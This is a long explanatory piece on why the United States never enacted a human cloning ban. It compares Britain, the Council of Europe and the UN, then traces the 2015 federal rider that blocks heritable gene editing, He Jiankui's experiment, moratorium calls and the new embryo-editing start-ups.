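The treatments were still only a hope. In 2004 and 2005, a South Korean team led by Hwang Woo Suk announced that it had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, but investigators found that it had fabricated the results. In mid-2006, British and American laboratories were still trying to do what Hwang had claimed. Supporters of the full ban could reasonably say that Congress was protecting a speculative benefit, though supporters of research could reply that nobody would learn whether the treatments worked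 if Congress made the experiments a crime.

### Why each side preferred no law

Tegmark expects experts to settle the wording of a ban once there is wide agreement on the goal. Almost everyone in Congress agreed that nobody should clone a child, but they deadlocked over the wording. The drafters had to choose which step in cloning to outlaw. Bond, Weldon and Brownback chose creating the embryo, while Feinstein, Kennedy and Greenwood chose transferring it to a womb.

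Opponents of abortion considered a ban only on implanting cloned embryos worse than no ban, because laboratories could still make the embryos, which would then have to die. Joel Brind, a biology professor, made this point in a letter that Bond read into the record in 1998, and called such a law "worse than no legislation at all". Bond also doubted that the government could stop a clinic from implanting an embryo once laboratories had a supply of them. Smith also objected that Feinstein's 2002 bill would have overridden state bans on cloning.

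Supporters of research cloning had equally strong reasons to reject the full ban. It would have threatened scientists with prison, whereas without a federal law they could carry on with private money. John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, called Weldon's bill "half right" and "half wrong". He warned the House that its ban on imports would keep out even a cure for cancer if foreign scientists had used research cloning to develop it (Congressional Record, 2001).

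Opponents of all cloning therefore preferred a full ban to no law, and no law to a narrow ban, while supporters of research preferred a narrow ban to no law, and no law to a full ban. Each side had enough votes in the Senate to block the ban it liked least, so both ended up with their second choice, no law.

The industry's first choice may have been no new law. The Congressional Research Service reported that biotechnology companies and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine preferred FDA regulation to any new act of Congress. In 2001, some critics suspected that the companies supported Greenwood's bill mainly to defeat Weldon's, and that they hoped the Senate would pass neither. The lobby's inactivity after it won in 1998 fits that suspicion.

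If these rankings are right, opponents of all cloning would vote down a narrow ban even if it were the only bill on offer. In 2001, members who rejected Greenwood's substitute knew they could vote for the full ban afterwards, so their votes did not test this prediction. The test came in June 2007, when Democrats controlled the House and Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, brought up a bill to ban cloning, which it defined as implanting a cloned embryo. She used a fast procedure that required a two-thirds majority, which came to 278 votes. The bill got 204, with 14 Republicans in favor and 182 against.

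Weldon said that in this case "half a loaf is worse" than none (SpaceDaily, *US House Defeats Cloning Bill*). On the day of the vote, the White House threatened to veto any bill that allowed research cloning (Fry-Revere 2007, *The House Votes on Cloning*). Some Republicans may have been protesting against the haste, and the veto threat meant that the vote would probably have no practical effect. Even so, 182 Republicans voted against a bill that banned only what almost everyone wanted banned. In 2001, 143 Democrats had done much the same when they voted against the full ban after the narrower one had failed.

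A moratorium might have suited both sides, since opponents would have got an immediate halt and scientists a chance to resume later. But a temporary halt left the central dispute unsettled. *The American Prospect* complained that the Center's petition gave no date or condition for ending its moratorium, which made it hard to tell from a permanent ban. The cost of waiting also seemed low. Nobody had shown that human reproductive cloning worked, and the FDA said that it could prevent any attempt. (The same dispute left the United Nations with only a non-binding declaration in 2005.)

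### What restrains cloning instead

The FDA set out its claim to authority over human cloning in its *Letter about Human Cloning*, sent to research ethics boards in October 1998, and said it would refuse permission while major safety questions remained. In April 2001 the agency investigated a West Virginia laboratory that belonged to Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a religious sect, and the laboratory closed soon afterwards. Clonaid later announced the birth of a cloned baby outside the United States but never produced proof.

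The FDA's claim to authority over human cloning has two weaknesses. First, its legal basis is disputed. Some legal scholars see no basis for treating a cloned embryo as a drug, and James Sensenbrenner, the Republican who managed Weldon's bill on the House floor, called the FDA's authority unclear and untested. Second, the Center for Genetics and Society points out that the agency can consider only whether a procedure is safe and effective, not whether it is ethical. The FDA might therefore have no grounds to refuse a safe method. In August 2026, the agency still asserted authority over attempts to clone a human being on its web page *Therapeutic Cloning and Genome Modification*.

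Limits on federal funding also affect research cloning. Since 1996, a rider called the Dickey Amendment has barred the health department from funding the creation of human embryos for research, or research that destroys them. The rider covers embryos made by cloning. President Clinton's 1997 directive extended the bar on funding human cloning to every federal agency. Neither measure applies to laboratories that don't use federal money. The FDA's website still describes the cloning technique as legal under federal law but ineligible for federal research money, though it dates that restriction to 2002.

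Private investors had another reason for caution, because from 2004 Congress also used its spending laws to stop the Patent Office from issuing patents on human organisms. A company might therefore not have been able to patent what it developed. This gave Rifkin's signers part of what they wanted on patents, although Congress never passed the cloning ban.

State laws vary more. The Congressional Research Service counted 13 states that prohibited reproductive cloning in April 2006. Six of them (Arkansas, Indiana, Iowa, Michigan, North Dakota and South Dakota) also prohibited research cloning, while California and New Jersey expressly permitted it. Arizona and Missouri restricted only the use of public funds. The list may well have changed since, because some of these laws were temporary. Louisiana's had expired in 2003, and Rhode Island's was due to expire in 2010. In the 37 states without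 a prohibition in 2006, a privately funded clinic that wanted to clone a child would have faced few legal obstacles beyond the FDA's untested claim of authority over cloning.

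## Bans on human cloning outside the United States

Other governments were banning reproductive cloning while Congress argued. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty against it for signature in January 1998, eleven months after the news of Dolly. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001. The United Nations tried to write a worldwide treaty but failed because of the same dispute about embryos that stopped Congress.

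### A treaty that left "human being" undefined

The European treaty is a protocol to the Oviedo Convention of 1997, an agreement on medicine and human rights that also restricts heritable changes to genes. Article 1 of the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any attempt to create a human being "genetically identical" to another, living or dead, which it defines as having the same genes in the cell nucleus. Without that definition, somebody could have argued that a clone grown in a donor's egg was not identical, because it inherits a few genes from the egg. States may not make exceptions to the ban, though they can leave the treaty on a few months' notice.

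The protocol covers research cloning only if an embryo counts as a human being. The drafters left that question to each country's law and took no position on cloning cells for research, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998). A state that regards embryos as human beings can therefore read the protocol as a ban on all human cloning. The Netherlands declared on signing that it understood "human being" to mean only people who have been born.

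The drafters could leave the protocol vague because Article 18 of the Oviedo Convention already forbids creating embryos for research, and only states that ratify the convention can ratify the protocol. Countries that wanted to allow research cloning had reason to join neither.

By November 2025, 24 states had ratified the protocol, including Spain, Greece, Switzerland and Turkey, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Nine more, including France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, had signed but not ratified. Britain and Germany had not signed, nor had the United States, Canada and Japan, which were also eligible. Countries outside the protocol can still ban cloning under their own laws, and Germany has a strict ban.

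Britain did not sign the protocol because it had not yet decided whether to join the parent convention. A health minister, Baroness Hayman, assured the House of Lords that British law and practice already reflected the protocol's principles, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. A judge ruled otherwise in November 2001.

### Britain's ban took nineteen days

A 1990 British law required a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to create or use a human embryo outside the body. Government lawyers advised in 1997 that this covered cloned embryos too, so the authority could refuse to license reproductive cloning and still permit research. In December 2000 the House of Commons voted to add the study of serious diseases to the permitted purposes of embryo research, by 368 votes to 176 according to The Christian Institute's *Human Cloning vote*. The Lords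 agreed the following month.

Ministers had promised a separate law against reproductive cloning, and that promise helped make the research acceptable. Anne Begg, a Labour MP who strongly supported research cloning, later said the promise had reassured her. Liberal Democrats in the Lords had asked for the ban so that fears about cloned babies would not confuse the debate about research.

The ProLife Alliance, which opposed all cloning, challenged the government's reading of the 1990 law. The law defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and cloning involves no fertilisation. The High Court accepted this argument on 15 November 2001. The ruling removed the only legal control on human cloning in Britain, so for the moment anybody there could clone a human embryo, for research or for birth, without a licence.

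The government decided to ban reproductive cloning immediately and leave research cloning to the appeal courts. Its bill made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Lord Hunt, the minister in charge, told the Lords that the government did not intend to ban research on cloned embryos and would legislate to regulate it if the appeal failed (Hansard (2001)). He justified the hurry by citing Severino Antinori, an Italian doctor who wanted to clone babies, and an American company's announcement the day before that it had cloned a human embryo. The bill passed the Lords on 26 November and the Commons on 29 November, and became law on 4 December, according to the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001).

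Labour, which had a large majority, ordered its members to vote for the bill. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats let theirs vote as they wished, but spokesmen for both parties supported the bill. Liam Fox, the Conservative spokesman in the Commons, opposed all embryonic stem cell research, but he thought this bill was the wrong place to pursue that aim and did not oppose it. Weldon, who had similar views, voted against a narrow ban in Congress six years later.

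Some British opponents of research cloning reasoned more like Weldon. Edward Leigh, a Conservative, asked the Commons to reject the bill and wait for a fuller one, partly because the bill did not deal with research cloning. He lost by 49 to 288, according to Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*. The record lists names without parties, but about 40 of the 49 were Conservatives, and about 20 other Conservatives, including David Cameron, voted against Leigh. The bill then passed without a recorded vote. Because of Labour's orders, the size of the majority is weak evidence of what individual Labour members thought.

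Critics on both sides of the research question thought the bill was badly designed. It did not ban implanting a cloned embryo in an animal or an artificial womb, or sending one abroad. Lynne Jones, a Labour MP, argued that the government had its priorities backwards, since nobody could yet produce a cloned embryo fit to implant but anyone was now free to experiment. In the Lords, Baroness Knight used the phrase "some sledgehammer, some nut" to mock the use of the whole British Parliament to stop one Italian.

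Evan Harris, for the Liberal Democrats, also doubted that anyone was about to clone a baby in Britain. He supported the bill partly because banning reproductive cloning would counter the claim that research must lead to cloned babies. He expected the ban to help people who wanted the research. If he was right, opponents of research cloning would hurt their own cause by voting for the bill.

The government won its case in the Court of Appeal in 2002 and in the House of Lords, then the highest court, in 2003 (ICLR's *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*). Making cloned embryos required a licence again, and the authority later licensed two laboratories to make them for research (the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Why the Impasse on Human Cloning at the United Nations*, 2006). The 2001 Act lasted until October 2009, when Parliament replaced it with a rule in the main embryo law.

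Barnett and colleagues could fairly cite this case as support for their view. In November 2000, Prime Minister Tony Blair told a conference that Europe's biotechnology market might be worth $100 billion by 2005 and that he wanted Britain to be its hub. His government then outlawed reproductive cloning, which no member of either house of Parliament defended, but still allowed the cloning of embryos for research, which scientists and companies hoped to use.

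### The United Nations postpones a treaty by one vote

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty banning only reproductive cloning. That December the UN General Assembly set up a committee, open to every member state, to consider it. Costa Rica instead proposed a treaty banning all human cloning. The United States and the Holy See, a non-voting UN observer, supported this proposal. Arsanjani's *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (2006) describes the negotiations that followed as intense and emotional, with religious and cultural overtones, and says the participants sometimes seemed hopelessly stuck.

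By autumn 2003, 45 states, including Italy, Spain, Nigeria and the Philippines, were sponsoring a resolution for the broad ban. Fourteen others, including Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and Brazil, were sponsoring a narrower one. On 6 November, before the Assembly's legal committee could vote on either, Iran moved on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference to postpone the debate for two years.

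| Date | Body | Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Legal committee | Postpone the debate until 2005 | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 18 February 2005 | Legal committee | Recommend a declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | General Assembly | Adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

These figures come from the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* (2002), a running record that also lists how each country voted. All 14 sponsors of the narrow ban voted for delay, as did France and Germany. None of the 45 sponsors of the broad ban did, but two of them, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, did not take part in the vote. If either had voted against the delay, the vote would have been tied and the motion would have failed.

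Costa Rica's side, which wanted to ban cloning for research as well, had three times as many sponsors as the narrow ban on reproductive cloning and would probably have won a vote. The narrow ban's sponsors presumably knew this, and they helped to stop the talks rather than risk the broader treaty. Costa Rica's side had refused for two years to accept the narrow treaty as a first step. Each side preferred no treaty to the other's, and members of Congress had ranked their options in the same way.

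In December the Assembly agreed without a vote to return to the subject the following year, a shorter delay than Iran had asked for. By then the broad ban had about 60 co-sponsors and the narrow one about 20, but the two sides were no closer to a text both would accept. On 19 November 2004, the legal committee turned to a non-binding declaration instead, as McCook reported in *UN proposes cloning compromise*.

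### A declaration that each side could read its own way

The UN declaration asks states to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. Opponents of research cloning read this as a call for a complete ban, and *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms*, a report by the Catholic campaign group C-Fam, celebrated a "historic pro-life victory". But a government that sees nothing undignified in the research can argue that the wording does not cover it. The Council of Europe had also used ambiguous wording in 1998, when it left "human being" undefined, but the ambiguity satisfied fewer people at the UN. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, the British ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, complained that the text might "sow confusion" about an important field of research.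 Many Islamic states abstained, reportedly because they saw no consensus on whether embryonic stem cell research was legitimate medicine or the destruction of human life.

The Washington Times (2005) reported that the United States worked behind the scenes for the declaration and that President Bush welcomed the result. His government was asking other countries to ban a practice that was still legal in the United States when privately funded.

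The declaration also calls on states to prevent the exploitation of women. The Center for Bioethics and Culture (2005), which supported a full ban, traced this clause to feminists who did not want biotechnology companies buying eggs from poor women. Norsigian had made a similar argument to Congress, so the international campaign crossed ideological lines to some extent, even though governments did the voting.

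The UN's record has 84 votes in favour, though some accounts, including the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, give 87. Thirty-six of the 191 members were absent. Seven countries, including Russia and Nigeria, said afterwards that they had meant to vote yes. Their votes would have brought the total to 91, still less than half the membership.

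A country's vote did not reliably reflect its own policy. Canada voted against the declaration although research cloning was a crime there. France and Germany had proposed the narrow treaty together four years earlier, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it. Switzerland and Liechtenstein had sponsored the narrow ban in 2003 but voted for the declaration, while Spain moved in the opposite direction.

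No treaty followed the declaration. In 2008 a UNESCO ethics panel considered whether to reassess it in light of new science, according to the UN News Centre's *General Assembly ban on all human cloning to be reconsidered* (2008).

### Why splitting the question worked in Britain

Britain banned reproductive cloning by dealing with cloning research separately, and a proposed UN treaty failed when the two issues were combined. But separating them doesn't guarantee that a ban will pass, since the US House rejected DeGette's 2007 bill, which left research alone as the British Act did.

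The British Parliament had voted for research cloning by large majorities in both chambers before it considered the ban. Leigh admitted that he was in a minority and said he respected the will of the House. Defeating the bill would not have brought him any closer to stopping the research. In the United States, research cloning was legal only because Congress had never decided whether to allow it, so opponents still had reason to hold out for a full ban.

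Leigh's side also had no way to block the bill. A British government with a large Commons majority can pass most of what it wants, whereas in the United States 41 senators can stop a bill and the president can veto one. If British opponents had held that power, Fox's willingness to accept a partial ban would have mattered much more.

Even a clear majority at the UN would have achieved little, because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and Britain and China were unlikely to ratify one that outlawed research they wanted to do. Supporters of a narrow treaty could have gone ahead without the others, as the countries that wanted to ban landmines did in 1997. They never tried, perhaps because each could ban reproductive cloning at home and had little to fear from a clone born somewhere else.

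## How germline editing came to be blocked

Congress voted on cloning bans for almost ten years and never enacted one. But it blocked heritable gene editing with almost no debate in December 2015, eight months after Chinese scientists published the first attempt to edit human embryos. The block is a rider of about 100 words in the law that funds the FDA.

### How the rider works

A trial needs an exemption from the FDA, which normally takes effect 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. A rider that only stopped the FDA from spending money on reviews would therefore have backfired, because trials that implant edited embryos could have begun without review.

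The rider's second sentence closes that route by providing that such an application "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never start. ERLC (2024), from the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, quotes this wording from a House bill for fiscal year 2025. Congress has enacted the same words since 2015.

The rider works only if the FDA has authority over edited embryos. As with cloning, no court seems to have ruled on the agency's claim to that authority. If a court rejected the claim, a clinic would not need an exemption, so the rider would not block anything.

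Scientists can still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money, as long as nobody tries to start a pregnancy. The rider also doesn't restrict editing cells that patients don't pass on to their children. The FDA approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease, in 2023, and doctors in Philadelphia have since changed a single letter of DNA in the liver cells of a baby with a rare metabolic disorder, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). If such a treatment goes wrong, the patient's children are unlikely to inherit the mistake.

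### A clause that few people noticed

Robert Aderholt chaired the House subcommittee that writes the FDA's budget, so he was well placed to add a clause to it. The House introduced its budget bill on 17 June 2015. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) reported that the bill also directed the FDA to set up a committee that included religious experts to review a forthcoming study of embryos with three genetic parents.

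The study concerned mitochondrial replacement, which doesn't use CRISPR. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and have a little DNA of their own. A mother with faulty mitochondria can pass a severe disease to her children. To prevent this, a doctor can move the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and then fertilise it. The child gets nearly all its genes from the two parents and a few from the donor. According to WUGA's *House Committee Votes To Continue Ban On Genetically Modified Babies* (2019), an NPR report, this procedure originally prompted the rider.

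The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, finished the study in February 2016. It concluded that trials could be ethical if doctors at first implanted only male embryos, because men don't pass on their mitochondria. By then the rider was law, and the FDA said it could not consider any such trial.

The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion group, called Aderholt's clause the only new pro-life item in that year's spending law. Unlike the Dickey Amendment, which governs only federal research money, the clause reached private clinics, at least for edited embryos.

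The final law was a $1.1 trillion package, and Business Insider's *Congress just put a massive roadblock in the way* pointed out that President Obama had to sign it or face a government shutdown. He may not have minded the clause, since his science adviser, John Holdren, had written in May 2015 that altering the human germline for clinical purposes was a line not to be crossed for the time being. A Democratic administration thus accepted a rider that a Republican subcommittee chairman and his anti-abortion allies had brought about.

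The rider was almost six months old when an international summit on gene editing met in Washington at the start of December, so the summit can't have inspired it, although Business Insider presented the ban as following the summit. The summit's organisers reached a similar conclusion. They thought it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society that the use was appropriate. But they wanted laboratory research to continue and expected to revisit the question as knowledge improved. Better safety data would have changed little for many of the rider's supporters, because they object to experiments on embryos altogether.

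### He Jiankui and the call for a moratorium

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He said he had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, so that the girls would resist infection. *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) gives their names as Lulu and Nana. A Chinese court later convicted He of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison.

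The 2015 summit statement had not stopped He Jiankui. Scientists condemned his experiment almost unanimously, but disagreed about what to do next. The organisers of the 2018 summit, where he spoke, called his work irresponsible but suggested it was time to define a path towards properly run trials. Campaigners wanted enforceable moratoria instead. The Center for Genetics and Society and Human Genetics Alert, a British group, organised a statement calling for them, which 14 organisations and 136 individuals signed immediately, according to the Center's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum*.

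In March 2019, scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on germline editing. The lead author was Eric Lander, then head of the Broad Institute, a genetics centre in Massachusetts, and his co-authors included two pioneers of CRISPR editing, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier. They proposed that each country pledge to allow no pregnancies involving germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad agreement at home. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, strongly backed the idea.

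Some leading scientists would not support the proposed moratorium. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who had chaired the organising committees of both summits, distrusted rigid rules in a field that was changing quickly. Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR, did not sign the proposal either, and by December 2019 she was arguing in *Science* that moratoria were no longer strong enough and that governments needed to regulate.

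The moratorium's supporters also disagreed, but about whether germline editing should be allowed in the distant future. Lander stressed that a moratorium was not the goal in itself. The Center for Genetics and Society endorsed his call because it believed careful deliberation would end in a permanent ban. In the cloning dispute, a moratorium had left the two sides fighting over research that scientists wanted to do immediately. But hardly any respectable scientist wanted to implant an edited embryo in 2019, so people who wanted to delay the practice and people who wanted to ban it forever could both support a moratorium.

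### The test of 2019

After Democrats won the House in 2018, Sanford Bishop became chairman of the subcommittee that Aderholt had once chaired. Bishop removed Aderholt's rider from the bill, which the subcommittee approved on 23 May 2019. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?*, scientists, patients' advocates and bioethicists had been challenging the rider, and their main interest was mitochondrial replacement.

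The full committee met twelve days later, and Aderholt offered an amendment to put the clause back. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019), Scientific American's *Congress Revives Ban on Altering the DNA of Human Embryos* and WUGA's coverage together record the arguments well.

| Member | Position on 4 June | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Aderholt, Republican, Alabama | Restore the rider | "Too many unknowns" in editing embryos |
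| Jeff Fortenberry, Republican, Nebraska | Restore it | His daughter had survived heart defects thanks to medicine that joined innovation to ethics; he feared "maverick bioengineers" |
| Kay Granger, Republican, Texas | Restore it | Paying the FDA to review such risky research would be irresponsible |
| Sanford Bishop, Democrat, Georgia | Restore it for now | A safeguard until the committees that set health policy take up the question |
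| Nita Lowey, Democrat, New York, committee chairwoman | Restore it, reluctantly | Editing had risks, but she disliked a blanket refusal that Congress had never debated |
| Debbie Wasserman Schultz, Democrat, Florida | Voted no | She carries a gene variant that raises the risk of cancer, and her descendants might one day be able to remove it |

The amendment on edited embryos passed by voice vote, with near unanimous consent according to Catholic News Agency (2019), even though committee members voted with their parties on almost everything else that day. The same committee then approved the whole spending bill by 29 to 21 along party lines.

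Several Democrats, however, said they supported the ban reluctantly and asked other committees to investigate mitochondrial replacement, according to BioCentury's *House committee votes to reinstate human germline gene editing ban* (2019). Bishop believed the rider was blocking a treatment for "devastating and terrible diseases of children", but said a budget meeting was the wrong place to settle the matter. The Democrats mostly objected to the procedure Congress had used to adopt the clause in 2015, but they let it through by the same procedure.

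Outside Congress, Shoukhrat Mitalipov, a biologist in Oregon, said his team was ready to move towards trials of mitochondrial replacement, and complained that desperate families were going to countries with much looser oversight. Sean Tipton of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which had also preferred FDA regulation to a law on cloning, argued that lifting the rider would not produce gene-edited babies. Scientists would only have been able to submit a protocol, which the FDA could have refused.

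Some scientists suggested a compromise that would allow mitochondrial replacement and keep the ban on editing. The existing clause doesn't distinguish between the two, and the Center for Genetics and Society opposed dropping it. The Center doubted that replacement was as simple as its supporters claimed, and argued that families at risk already had ways to avoid passing on mitochondrial diseases. Aderholt and the Center's director, Darnovsky, wanted the same vote for different reasons, as Weldon and Norsigian had with cloning.

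This time the alliance won, probably in part because of where each side started. In 2001 cloning research was legal, so its defenders only had to stop a bill. In 2019 the ban on edited pregnancies already existed, and its opponents had to remove it from a law that the government needed in order to keep running. Republicans controlled the Senate and the White House and could have insisted on putting it back. He's experiment had also made Bishop's timing awkward. Supporters of the ban could even cite a study, published the day before the meeting, which suggested that the change He attempted shortens lives. (Xinzhu Wei and Rasmus Nielsen, the Berkeley scientists who wrote it, retracted it that October because of errors in the underlying data.)

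In July 2019, Democratic senators Dianne Feinstein of California and Jack Reed of Rhode Island joined Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, in introducing a resolution that opposed He Jiankui's experiment and called for international ethical standards for gene editing. Feinstein had led the resistance to the full cloning ban, so her sponsorship is better evidence of bipartisan agreement than a voice vote. But the resolution would not have created any law, and the Senate seems never to have voted on it.

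### The law in other countries

Europe restricted germline editing long before anyone could do it. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention of 1997 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to alter the genes of descendants. About 30 states have ratified it. Britain and Germany have not, though both forbid the practice under their own laws. In 2022 the Council of Europe's bioethics committee re-examined the article and decided that the conditions for changing it were not met.

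Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky, Katie Hasson and Timothy Krahn published the fullest survey of national rules, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, in 2020. They found that 75 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that no country expressly permits it. Only 23 countries prohibit laboratory research, and 11 expressly allow it. Darnovsky's organisation had given a lower figure in 2019, "over 40" countries, but that included only laws that ban the practice outright, while the survey also counted guidelines and treaties, which may carry no penalty. Two of the four researchers work for a group that campaigns against heritable editing, though others can easily check their count.

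When He Jiankui did his embryo-editing experiment, official Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade it, but no criminal statute mentioned edited embryos, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. Since March 2021, Chinese criminal law has expressly covered implanting edited or cloned embryos. South Africa may have moved in the opposite direction. Its 2024 research guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing, which some commentators took as permission, although a 2003 statute appears to forbid it.

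Britain has again banned some uses and allowed others. Its law bans implanting an embryo with edited genes, but regulators have licensed laboratory editing since 2016, and Parliament approved mitochondrial replacement in 2015. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births from the procedure. Australia legalised it in 2022. It remains unavailable in the United States because Congress never took up the question Bishop wanted it to discuss.

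### What parents would gain

Heritable editing has few medical uses that embryo screening doesn't already cover. A couple who risk passing on a disease can usually create several embryos by IVF, test them and implant a healthy one. Screening fails only when every embryo would inherit the disease, for example because both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States fit that description. The numbers are larger elsewhere. An international scientific report in 2020 suggested that there might be up to 200 such couples in India for one blood disorder, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle-cell disease.

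Mosaicism is also a technical obstacle. CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells, or edits them differently. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and these may look correctly edited when the rest are not. The 2020 report said it was "difficult to envision" a test that could check every cell before a pregnancy began.

So far, the ban fits Barnett and colleagues' argument that societies refuse technologies for which they have a good substitute. That might change if editing could be used for enhancement. Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream, told a conference in Berkeley in June 2025 that there was no real benefit in using germline editing against disease, because screening works. His slide described germline editing as "Only for Enhancement", and he said nearly everyone in the room would want a smarter baby. Geneticists doubt that editing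 could achieve this soon, since intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing. If they are wrong, legislators will be refusing something that many parents want.

### The companies

Several start-ups now hope to edit embryos commercially, as Undark and other outlets have reported.

| Company | Founder and backers | Plans | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Genomics, at first called Manhattan Project | Cathy Tie and a co-founder | Prevent genetic disease; change the rider | Announced 2025; closed March 2026 after a dispute between the founders |
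| Origin Genomics | Cathy Tie | Show that repairing genes in embryos is safe | Founded March 2026; testing on cells in New York |
| Preventive | Lucas Harrington; Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, invested | Find out whether editing can safely correct severe conditions | Research |
| Bootstrap Bio | Chase Denecke | Make genetic technology, including for height and intelligence, as ordinary as glasses | Has considered trials on adults in Honduras |

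Tie told NPR (2025) that the first of these companies would work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration, which favours deregulation and IVF, might relax the rules. Preventive has richer backers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also invested, and that the company was considering work in the United Arab Emirates.

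The founders' motives vary. One organiser of the Berkeley conference, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, thinks AI is quite likely to destroy the world and hopes a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing it. Paula Amato, a fertility doctor who advises Preventive, wants to begin with couples whose embryos would all inherit a serious disease. In June 2025, she expected the technology to be ready for patients in three to five years. Berry thought someone with enough money could do it abroad in 12 to 24 months. Three cell and gene therapy societies estimated that the safety research alone would take much more than a decade.

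In June 2026, a Columbia University team led by Dieter Egli reported that it had edited single-cell human embryos with base editing, which changes individual letters of DNA without cutting both strands. According to *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* (Brown, 2026), the team targeted a gene that affects cholesterol and genes that control fetal haemoglobin, and avoided the missing DNA and chromosome damage that earlier attempts had caused. Nucleus Genomics, an embryo-screening company, supported the work.

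The rider did not apply because nobody implanted the embryos. But Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that Alexis Komor, who helped to invent base editing, feared Egli's team had broken a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists. Komor called the study a gateway to enhancement. Licence terms are another private restraint. Undark found that the Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related method, forbids licensees to use them on the human germline. These terms mainly constrain companies, because non-profit laboratories need no written licence for internal research.

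Companies could try two ways around the rider without Congress repealing it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let patients use experimental treatments without the FDA's approval. That route looks doubtful, because such laws usually cover only treatments that have passed a first trial in people, which the rider prevents, and because a state can't waive federal law. Going abroad is easier. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, performed mitochondrial replacement in Mexico, and the resulting boy was born in 2016, months after the rider took effect.

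### Whether the coalition is holding

On 27 May 2025, before most of the companies had gone public, three organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing: the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry body. They had met scientists, bioethicists and religious leaders in Washington that March (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They cited weak evidence of safety, the small number of patients who need heritable editing, the rapid improvement of other therapies, and the lack of global ethical agreement (ISCT, 2025). The call has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*).

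These organisations have an interest in the outcome. Their members develop therapies that edit cells patients don't pass on, and a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against all gene editing. Edward Lanphier, then the Alliance's chairman, and several colleagues had made this argument in *Nature* in March 2015. Embryo editing could also be a cheap competitor. Harrington estimated in 2024 that it might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapies routinely cost millions per patient. Much of the industry wants a halt to germline editing, although the biotechnology lobby had been the best-organised opponent of a full ban during the cloning debates.

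The societies repeated their position in November 2025 in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, citing what they called commercial efforts to "normalize" the practice. Smith and Hunt (2026) made the case again in August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. Support among individual scientists is less certain. In a 2026 article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a Boston journalist described hearing from researchers who privately favour editing embryos but are too timid to say so. One of them, Michelle Lynn Hall, thought it "more humane to cure the disease earlier vs later". It is hard to know how many agree with her, since people who break with a consensus tend to do so quietly at first.

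Public opinion is also less settled than either side suggests. Armstrong cited Pew Research Center polling when he announced that he wanted to invest in embryo editing. In Pew's 2020 survey of 20 countries, a majority in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious condition present at birth, but majorities in 16 of them also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

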